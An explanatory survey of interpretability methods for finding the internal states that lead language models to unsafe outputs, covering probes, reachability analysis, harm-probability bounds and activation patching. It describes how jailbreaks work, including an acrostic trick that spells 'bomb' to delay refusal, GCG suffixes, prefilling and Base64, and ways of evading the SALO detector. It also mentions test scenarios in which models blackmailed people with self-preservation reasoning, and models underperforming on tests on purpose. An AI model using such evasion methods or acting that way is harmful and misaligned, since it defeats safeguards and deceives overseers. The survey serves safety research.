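# Detecting the internal pathways that lead a language model to unsafe outputs

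## What an internal pathway to an unsafe output is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, each time computing a probability for every piece that could come next. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like making weapons or committing fraud, but some inputs still lead a model to write what its developers meant to prevent. Before the unsafe text appears, the network passes through a long series of internal states, each a list of numbers. An internal pathway to an unsafe output is a chain of these states that ends in that output, with each state causally affecting the next. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives a common reason for studying a model's internal states, which is that tests comparing only inputs with outputs may miss dangerous behaviour, including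 deliberate underperformance on the tests themselves.

### From a request to the first word of a reply

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, refuses the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. The model will write an advertisement for cleaning with either one alone. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this request as a worked example, and it is a good illustration of what happens inside a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

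The model first splits the request into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth in the network, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Information that one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

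Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For position *i*, an attention head gives every position *j* up to and including *i* a weight A(i,j), takes the weighted sum of what it reads at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at *i*. The MLP works on each position separately, passing the vector there through a large set of neurons and adding their output back to the residual stream. The words "bleach" and "ammonia" are at different positions, and the danger comes from the combination. Attention therefore has to move information from one word to the other, or from both to a later position, before any MLP can respond to the two together.

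After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, which the model uses to pick a token. Claude's refusals usually begin "I apologize", so a high probability for "I" is a good sign that a refusal is coming. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the choice of token usually involves chance, the same internal state can lead to a refusal in one run and an unsafe answer in another.

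### Directions and features

An activation is the set of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position. In Llama-2-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 of them at each position. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers interpret activations using directions instead, which are fixed vectors in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, the concept's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction, and several concepts at once are represented by the sum of their vectors. Sharkey and colleagues report good evidence that this is true for some concepts, but also counterexamples to the claim that it is true for all.

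Models seem to represent far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, which is possible if only a few are present at a time. To separate these concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder has one direction for each entry in the list, and it rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its entry. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many nonzero entries. Each entry and its direction together are called a feature, and people can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

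A dictionary never rebuilds a model's activations exactly. When researchers ran GPT-4 on the output of a dictionary with 16 million features, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. A dictionary's features also depend on the text used to train it. Dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one.

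A person can read a pathway once its features are identified. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, that approximates what the MLPs compute. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated features for making a bomb, and then features for dangerous requests about weapons. Those in turn activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which raised the probability that the response would begin with "I".

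That chain ends in a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and it can work by keeping such a chain from forming. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model four words whose initials spell "bomb", and told it to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make a bomb. The model wrote the word and a sentence of explanation before it began to refuse. Their trace showed that each letter contributed to the output separately. Until the model had written the word, no internal state represented it, so nothing activated the states that lead to refusal.

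### Who decides that an output is unsafe

Every study in this field needs a judge, meaning a person or program that takes a request and a response and decides whether the attack succeeded. Some judges only search the response for set phrases, while many are language models themselves. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the provider's policy. Researchers want to know how often attacks succeed by that criterion, but the rate measures how often they succeed according to the judge. Two rates also measure different things if one counts an attacker's best of fifty tries and the other counts single tries.

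*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how far a judge's verdicts can depart from the criterion it is meant to apply. Human labellers rated 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges often did little better than guessing. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified harmful requests. Even when the judges all agreed, they could be wrong. However, these responses were harder to judge than an unfiltered set, because the labellers saw only those that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That filter removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge gets right.

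A judge's errors matter most for attacks that try many times. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, a hundred tries against a model that never complies will produce at least one false success about 63% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a prompt up to 10,000 times, had the highest success rate. It had the lowest after multiplying the rates by the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful. Newer judges still disagree with each other. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models.

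### Predicting an output and causing it

Three easily confused questions need different evidence: whether a model ever produces an unsafe output, which internal states precede it, and which of those states cause it. A single transcript proves that a model can produce an unsafe output, but even after many failed attempts to elicit one, the next could succeed. Researchers find the preceding states, which the next section defines formally, by recording activations over many runs and comparing the runs that end in unsafe outputs with the rest. To find causes, they have to change a state and see whether the output changes.

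Researchers usually compare recorded activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from an activation. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, so the weights form a direction. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained linear probes on four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The probes used the activation at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Their AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given only the identity of that first token did little better than chance.

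A probe this accurate might serve as an alarm, but the refusal may not depend on the direction the probe found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* how much a direction's accuracy at prediction can differ from its effect on the model's output. Their example is unrelated to safety, but it is useful because the right answer is known. They trained probes to read a person's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's activation at the end of the person's name. Then they took two people born in different decades, replaced the first activation's value along the probe's direction with the second's, and checked whether the model now gave the second person's decade. They also trained a direction to succeed at this swap, regardless of how well it predicted birth year.

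| How the direction was found | Error in predicting the year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swap itself | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The two error columns use different units, so only comparisons down a column mean anything. The best predictor was the worst cause: an error of 13.7 is what one gets by doing nothing. Emneby and colleagues trace this to the formula for the probe's weights. Along each principal component of the activations (the independent directions in which they vary), the weight is

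weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. If a component hardly varies, its variance is close to zero, and dividing by it blows up even a tiny accidental covariance into a huge weight. The probe then leans on components that the model makes no use of. A penalty keeps the divisor away from zero, which helps, though it does not guarantee a direction the model uses.

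Similarly, a feature can align with a probe without strongly influencing the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on true-or-false questions. Removing features that aligned only with the probe changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing features that also strongly influenced the answer, but it flipped far fewer answers. Probes for harmful requests can also respond to wording. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

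Some directions that predict harm also causally affect the model's behavior. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on two chat models that refused more than 90% of harmful requests. Removing a learned harm direction at one layer cut the refusal rate substantially, while removing it at an early or late layer cut the rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. A causal claim therefore has to specify the layer. It also requires an intervention, because probe accuracy alone would not have distinguished this direction from the birth-year one.

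### Pathways inside one token and across many

A chat model that answers straight away must choose between refusing and complying by the time it writes its first token, so the whole pathway can lie within the computation of that token. Other pathways include text the model has already written, because each token becomes input to the next computation. In the bomb jailbreak, for example, the model's own phrase "To make a bomb" activated the features that the prompt had failed to activate. But by then the model had started a sentence, and the probability that it would break off with "I" and refuse was only about 5%.

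Pathways can be longest in reasoning models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five answers from each chain. In all four models they studied, the degree of compliance varied much less among answers that shared a chain of thought than among answers that shared only the prompt, so the written reasoning partly determined how far the model complied. In one case, a model almost always complied when its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused in all 15 runs when its reasoning began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

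This seems to conflict with the probe that predicts refusal before any reasoning is visible, but both results can hold if the prompt settles most cases and the first written sentences settle many of the rest. Ri and colleagues also found that once a fifth of the reasoning was fixed, fresh continuations rarely changed the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew the identity-theft example from prompts they had selected because the outcome varied from one chain of thought to another. On those prompts, the outcome was often fixed after a single sentence in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but took shape more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

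A written reasoning step can also precede a harmful output without causing it. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels 56,931 sentences of reasoning by the part each plays in moving toward or away from harmful compliance. The labels describe what tends to come before harm, but they cannot establish which sentence made the difference. To test a sentence's effect, *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes resampling, which means having the model rewrite everything after a given point many times and comparing the outcomes with and without the sentence's content. In test scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did so, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

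### Three ways of looking

Researchers look for pathways in three main ways. The first is to change activations while the model runs and see how the output changes, for instance by copying an activation from one run into another. The second is to trace a single output back through the model's features. *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the bomb example, does this by replacing the MLPs with a more readable substitute and drawing a graph of the steps. The third is to run an automated search that repeatedly alters an input, guided by the model's responses, until the model fails, without touching the internals. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 70 works, found that most studies of circuits, the networks of components that carry out a task, dealt with simple grammar or arithmetic, and very few with real safety problems.

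## Internal states from which an unsafe output follows

A predecessor state is an internal state from which a language model goes on to an unsafe output. The unsafe output may be certain to follow, likely to follow, or merely possible. To make these three strengths exact, let *s* stand for everything inside the model that bears on the rest of its reply. For a transformer this is mainly the key–value cache, a record of every earlier position at every layer, which later attention steps read from. Given *s* and a rule for picking tokens, each possible continuation has a definite probability. Write H(*s*) for the total probability of the unsafe ones. Then:

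- *s* must lead to an unsafe output if H(*s*) = 1.
- *s* probably leads to one if H(*s*) is above a chosen threshold, such as one half.
- *s* could lead to one if some change *u* to the activations, no larger than a chosen limit, brings H(*s* + *u*) above that threshold.

H depends heavily on the rule for picking tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token, so there is only one continuation and H is either 0 or 1. Under ordinary sampling, nearly every token has at least a small probability, so H almost never reaches 1 until the model has written something unsafe.

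### Backward reachable tubes

Control theory has a well-developed account of states from which failure must follow. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) defines a system's backward reachable tube as the states from which it will inevitably fail "despite the best admissible control efforts". A car doing 100 km/h five metres from a wall is in the tube for a collision. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can save it. To compute the tube, engineers choose a safety score h that is negative only in failure states, and then give every state a value. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) writes this value as

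V(s) = sup_π inf_{t ≥ 0} h(s_t),

which is the lowest score the system will ever reach from *s* if the best possible policy π is in control. A negative value means that even the best policy ends in failure.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied this idea to language models in a method called BRT-Align. Their state z_t is the layer-20 activation of the last token, starting with the end of the prompt. Their safety score is ℓ(z_t) = 0.5 − c, where c is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the text so far is offensive. The failure set is every state with a score of zero or less. The value of a state is the lowest score from there to the end of the reply:

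V(z_t) = min ℓ(z_τ) for τ from t to T.

This formula does not include a policy. Karnik and Bansal also give a version that does, but they train the one without. A value of zero or less therefore means the model will write something offensive if nobody intervenes.

A small network learns to estimate V from z_t. Its training targets come from a recursion that runs backwards from the last token, where V(z_T) = ℓ(z_T):

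V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})).

Suppose a reply has three tokens with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. With γ = 0.99, the setting Karnik and Bansal used, the last token's value is −0.2, the middle token's is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.195, and the first token's is −0.189. The first token's value is negative even though the text at that point is harmless. A simpler variant skips the recursion and labels every state in a reply with the final score.

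Karnik and Bansal trained both variants on five open models, using prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. They also tried steering the models. Whenever the estimated value fell below a threshold, they sampled many small vectors, added to the activation the one that raised the value most, and let the model continue.

| Model | First flagged token, with recursion | First flagged token, final score only | Offensive replies that steering made inoffensive (with recursion) |
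|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.8 | 13.5 | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.2 | 13.4 | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 11.8 | 14.4 | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | 7.4 | 10.1 | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.3 | 28.9 | 67% |

The recursive version flagged replies an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive completion. On Llama-2-7B, it flagged 98.5% of the replies that turned out offensive and 25% of those that did not. Two earlier methods did far worse on the same model, with one flagging nearly every reply and the other almost none. Because Llama-2-7B wrote offensive replies to only 4% to 14% of prompts, depending on the dataset, a 25% false-alarm rate means that 61% to 86% of the alarms would be false.

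The formula has no policy, so it picks out states from which harm follows if the model runs undisturbed. The control theorist's tube contains only states from which no control can prevent harm. The last column of the table shows that this difference is large: steering prevented more than half of the offensive replies on every model, so the prompts that led to the prevented replies were not in that tube.

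### What the tube leaves out

One of BRT-Align's three simplifications is to use a single activation as the state, although the next token depends on the whole key–value cache. Two conversations could have the same layer-20 activation at the last token and continue quite differently, because attention also uses the keys and values cached at earlier positions, which can differ. Karnik and Bansal chose the smaller state because the cache grows with every token, which makes it impractical to analyse. As a result, z_t does not determine what comes next, and V can only give an estimate based on what usually followed similar activations in training.

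The failure set is also narrow. The classifier learned offensive language from about 58 million tweets, so a polite and accurate guide to laundering money would probably pass as safe. In one published example, the monitor flagged a reply in which GPT-OSS-20B explained the grammar of a swear word. The classifier supplied both the training labels and the ground truth for the accuracy figures, so those figures measure how well V predicts the classifier's labels. Karnik and Bansal note that their work does not yet cover misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or jailbreaks.

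Finally, the assumption of greedy decoding means that a state counts as safe if its most likely continuation is a refusal, no matter how much probability the model assigns to harmful alternatives. Deployed chat models usually sample from these probabilities, so they will sometimes produce the harmful alternatives.

### Adding up the harmful continuations

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measure what greedy decoding hides. They define the harmful reachability of a prompt as the probability that a continuation sampled from the model is one the judge calls harmful. For continuations of L tokens,

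H_L(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y that the judge calls harmful.

Imagine a model that starts to comply with a dangerous request 5% of the time, and goes on to cause harm in 80% of those cases. The other 95% of the time it starts to refuse, but 1% of those replies drift into harm anyway. The reachability is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.04 + 0.0095 = 0.0495.

The most likely outcome by far is a safe refusal, and a test that uses greedy decoding would record one. But someone who samples 100 replies has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one that is harmful. The probability of a harmful reply is below 5% before the model writes its first word and 80% once it has started to comply, so only the later state is one that probably leads to harm.

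The same arithmetic works on trees of any depth. Each complete continuation gets a value of 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. Each earlier state gets the average of the values of the possible states one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. BRT-Align's recursion also works backwards, but it takes a minimum along one path instead of an average over many.

No computer could build the whole tree, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives an astronomical number of even short continuations. At each of eight steps, Kapoor and colleagues keep the most likely next token, and add the second most likely only if the first has less than 99% of the probability. This leaves at most 256 continuations. They assign any discarded probability to an "unknown" outcome, so the result can only understate what the judge would find in the full tree. The reduced tree holds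 at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the total probability if the kept tokens cover 99% at every step, but it may hold less if two tokens sometimes fall short of 99%.

Four open models refused all 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark under greedy decoding, but their harmful reachability varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.004 for two sizes of Qwen2.5 to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. To test this measure, Kapoor and colleagues wrapped 30 of the requests in 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 replies to each combination, and had a different judge score them. Prompts with higher reachability produced harmful replies more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. This is decent evidence that the measure orders prompts correctly. Its absolute values are less reliable because they depend on which model acts as the judge, and because eight tokens are often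 only enough to show that a reply has begun to comply.

### Bounds on rare harm

When the probability of harm is very small, sampling can't bound it tightly without a very large number of replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way of bounding an unknown probability from repeated trials. If *n* sampled replies are all harmless, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The lower end stays at zero until a harmful reply appears in the sample. The upper end is still 3.6% after 100 harmless replies, and getting it below one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless replies.

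Their alternative is to search the tree of continuations for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful output, since unexplored branches can only add to it. To guide the search, they take the average activation over 64 harmful responses and subtract the average over 64 harmless ones. The search prioritizes partial replies that are probable and whose activations point along this difference. If the direction is a poor guide, the search wastes time on harmless branches and the bound comes out low but still correct, which makes this an appealing way to use an unreliable interpretability method.

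One experiment tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a request for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling found nothing harmful and gave upper bounds of around 4% to 5% on the probability of a harmful reply. The search found harmful replies and gave lower bounds that rose with temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens, from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at 0.2 to 6 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.8. Even at 0.8, the upper and lower bounds are about five orders of magnitude apart.

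The bounds are also only as reliable as the test for harm, which labeled a reply harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. One reply from another model, Phi-4, was labeled harmful though it consisted of only a stray abbreviation and one chemical name.

### States that a push can tip over

The weakest kind of predecessor state leads to harm only after something changes it. Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, looked for such states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined jailbreak texts from the internet with questions about cybercrime and recorded the activations just before the first output token. A classifier using layer 9 activations predicted which prompts would succeed with 69.4% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for one using only an embedding of the text. They then took the difference between the average "jailbroken" and "safe" activations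 and added it to the model's activations on prompts it had handled safely.

The effect was small. Chia and Pan first selected 99 prompts on which two trial pushes had both produced a jailbreak. In five further runs of each, compared with ten runs without the push, only nine of the 99 prompts showed a statistically significant increase in jailbreaks. At the 5% level they used, chance alone could account for up to five. Random pushes produced no significant increase on those nine prompts, which is some evidence of a real effect, but nine prompts about one kind of crime are limited evidence.

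The definition needs a limit on the size of the push, because a large enough push can make a model write almost anything. In the BRT-Align steering experiments on Qwen2-1.5B, for example, Karnik and Bansal allowed pushes of length up to 100, while the longest layer-20 activation had a length of 80. A push of that size can overwrite the activation entirely, so its success does not show that the original state was close to a safe one. Bounded latent attacks, which search for the most damaging push within a fixed limit, make the word "could" in the definition more precise.

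### Refusal signals over layers and tokens

Many detectors read a single activation at the last token of the prompt, often along the refusal direction, whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, argue that this is the wrong place to look. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct two questions, "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", and copied activations from the first run into the second, three layers at a time. At each position, they checked whether the copied activations made the model refuse to explain how to make a cake.

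Copying from the words before "bomb" had no effect because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Copying from "bomb" caused refusals from the early layers onward. At the question mark right after it, the early layers had no effect, but the middle layers had the strongest effect of all. The effect then weakened and recovered only partly at the last token. Forty pairs of prompts gave the same pattern, with the effective layers getting deeper as the tokens got further from the harmful word. Hu and colleagues call this path the refusal trajectory.

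Jailbreaks that add a suffix to a harmful request may be detectable because attention reads nothing from later positions. The suffix cannot alter what the model computed while reading the request and can only interfere afterwards. The SALO detector takes the activations from a band of layers at every token, scans them with small filters that each cover three layers and two, three or five tokens, and keeps the strongest response from each filter. Its training data contained ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, with known jailbreaks filtered out.

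Hu and colleagues tested SALO on three models against three attacks: GCG, which optimises a suffix of apparent nonsense; AutoDAN, which evolves a fluent jailbreak prompt; and prefilling, which writes the first words of the model's reply for it. They set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the XSTest benchmark. SALO caught at least 85% of the prompts under every attack. A linear probe did about as well in some cases, but caught only 32% of AutoDAN prompts on Mistral-7B, compared with SALO's 98.8%. Averaging the filters' responses over the whole prompt, instead of keeping the strongest response, cut SALO's detection of AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3.1-8B from 100% to zero.

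SALO also worked fairly well when the attacker optimised the suffix to evade it, catching 84.3% of the prompts. Only 7% of the attacks produced harmful content, because many of the evading suffixes scrambled the request's meaning. But this attacker prioritised evasion far more than getting a harmful answer, so a better-balanced attack might be more effective. SALO also misses requests in a code such as Base64 if the model never decodes their meaning.

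SALO detects harmful requests, which is different from predicting harmful outputs. Qwen2.5-7B refused 97.9% of unmodified harmful requests on its own, and SALO flagged 99% of those requests, so most of its alarms came before a refusal. The trajectory marks a point where the model has responded to the harm in the request, and a jailbreak succeeds if something later stops that response from reaching the output. The copying experiments show that these activations are enough to cause a refusal, but they do not show that they are necessary for refusal, or what goes wrong between the harmful word and the reply.

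Results from reasoning models appear to conflict with this. Ri and colleagues tested probes at 20 points along the prompt. The probes predicted the final outcome weakly for most of the prompt and much better near the end. Two differences in the experiment could explain this. Ri and colleagues read the final layer, while the refusal trajectory is strongest in the middle layers. They also aligned prompts by relative length, so the harmful words fell at different points and averaging would have blurred any peak just after them.

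### Finding the step that settles the outcome

A reasoning model's state just before an unsafe answer includes a long stretch of written reasoning. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained a linear probe on the activations during that reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be unsafe. The probe beat every text-based method, including human readers and highly capable language models, and it worked even on early parts of the reasoning. But its score does not show which step made the answer unsafe, or whether any single step did.

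Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find out, with 100 rewrites from the start of each sentence. They kept the rewrites in which the replacement sentence meant something different, and compared the resulting answers with those that followed the original sentence. The sentence's importance is

D_KL[p(answer | sentence replaced) ‖ p(answer | sentence kept)],

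where D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. On ten difficult maths problems, this method made calculation steps look most important, because the forced answer changes as soon as the model has done the calculation. Resampling gave more weight to sentences that set a plan or turned back from an earlier idea. Once the model has a plan, it will usually do the calculation with or without a particular sentence. The sentence just before a change in the outcome may therefore only carry out a plan set in an earlier one.

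After a sentence is deleted and the reasoning is resampled, a model often repeats the deleted idea a few sentences later. In its blackmail experiments, *Thought Branches*, a follow-up with four reasoning models, resamples again each time the idea returns and counts the attempts needed to remove it. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had little effect on the decision. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the victim a threat to expose an affair, had more effect. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail changed the outcome little on average, while sentences with similar content that the model itself produced on resampling had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A test that inserts an outside warning may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning controls the result.

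Some influences are spread across many steps of reasoning, with no single decisive one. In another experiment from *Thought Branches*, a model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and its reasoning never mentioned the hint. When the same model received more and more of this reasoning without the hint, its preference for the wrong answer usually grew gradually. The hint had slightly biased many choices in the reasoning. For example, the model stopped to reconsider less often, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often.

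Ri and colleagues ran a similar test on safety decisions. They looked for points where the written reasoning switched from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse, and generated 100 final answers from just before and just after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches, depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference to the answers. The outcome was mostly settled already, even when the model appeared to be weighing up the request.

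Two models might get the same alarming score on a probe, one because it did not recognise the request as harmful and the other because it recognised the harm and complied anyway. They would need different repairs, but it is hard to tell the two cases apart from the text that came before the failure. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined 129 harmful responses from two small models fine-tuned on reasoning data, and found that 67% mentioned safety or ethics in the reasoning. The paper concludes that the models recognised the harm and complied anyway. *HarmThoughts* found that 70% of the reasoning traces that turned harmful did so directly, with no nearby sentence that raised a safety concern or argued one away. Both figures may be right, because the studies used different models and a concern can appear in a trace far from the point where it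 turns harmful. Neither study shows whether recognising the harm influenced the answer.

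## Changing activations to find causes

Researchers can test whether an internal state influenced a model's answer by copying in an activation from another run (activation patching), removing part of the computation (ablation), or adding a chosen direction to the activations (steering). These interventions support different conclusions.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Patching starts with two prompts that are nearly the same but lead to different outputs. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents the technique to non-experts, uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". Here the first is the source prompt and the second is the target prompt. The experiment takes three runs:

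1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.

If the model's output now shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation held information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the third run at other layers and positions shows where the model holds that information.

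The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Researchers often rescale it, as *A Implies B* (2024) does in a study of logical reasoning, so that 0 means no change from the target run and 1 means a full switch to the source run's behaviour:

recovery = (patched − target) / (source − target).

If the logit difference is 4 in the source run, −2 in the target run and 2.5 after patching, the recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. The patch moved the logit difference three quarters of the way from the target run's value to the source run's.

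Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probabilities because components add to the residual stream, so their effects on the logits roughly add too. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can mislead when a patch breaks the model, because this tends to bring the two logits closer together. In the example, a patch that wiped out any preference between the cities would score (0 + 2) / 6, or a third, without carrying any information about Paris. Checking each logit separately helps catch this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, after finding that results are sensitive to such details of method.

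The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it represents the landmark. Neither patch would reveal a component that does the same thing on the original prompt and the one it is patched from. A request about bombs and a request about cakes differ in topic as well as in danger, so a patch between them can transfer information about either.

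### What suffices and what is needed

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request and answers a similar harmless one. Copying an activation from the refusing run into the answering run tests whether that activation is sufficient to cause a refusal. Replacing an activation in the refusing run with the one from the answering run tests whether the original was necessary for the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first experiment denoising and the second noising, and they stress that neither result implies the other.

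Two components, A and B, might each signal harm to a third, which triggers the refusal. If the third needs both signals, copying A alone into the harmless run does not cause a refusal, but removing A from the harmful run prevents one. If either signal is enough, copying A into the harmless run causes a refusal, but removing A from the harmful run changes nothing because B's signal remains. In the second case, a researcher who only removes components one at a time would miss both causes.

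A state that is enough to restore an output need not be where the pathway begins. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words to predict "Prize". Copying in the neuron's output restores the prediction by itself because it already contains the result of the earlier steps, but copying in the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Removing the head, the neuron or either word prevents the prediction, which shows that all four are needed.

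These conclusions hold only for the prompts compared. An activation that is enough to cause a refusal on one pair of requests may not be enough on another, and a component the model needs to refuse requests about explosives may be irrelevant to refusing requests about fraud.

Ablation needs no second prompt. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Both test whether a behaviour depends on the activation, but less precisely than patching, because they remove everything the activation carried. If a model stops refusing after an ablation, it may have lost the ability to recognise harm or to write coherent sentences. Zero is also an arbitrary value that an activation may never come near in normal use, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that zero ablation is especially likely to produce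 abnormal states.

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a strength. If this changes the behaviour, v can control it at that strength. But the model may not rely on v when it isn't steered.

Patching can also test a direction, by copying only the part of an activation that lies along it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable Before Actionable*, using 100 pairs of prompts that asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between a weather tool and a calculator. They used other prompts to estimate a direction that separates instructions from data. At layers 18 to 22, copying only the part along this direction switched the tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while copying everything except that part switched it in 4% to 7%. At layers 8 to 16, copying the part along the direction never switched the tool, although probes could already distinguish instructions from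 data. These results show that the tool choice is sensitive to the direction in the later layers. But the prompts in each pair were both instructions and differed in which tool they asked for, so the direction probably carries more than the distinction between instructions and data.

### How much of an effect passes through a component

Causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework that predates language models, makes these measurements exact. Its question is how much of a cause's effect travels through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Let *a* be the harmful prompt, *a′* the harmless one, and M(a) the component's activation on *a*. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the model reads the harmful prompt but the component has its activation from the harmless one. The two patching experiments then measure

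- copying in: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- taking out: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

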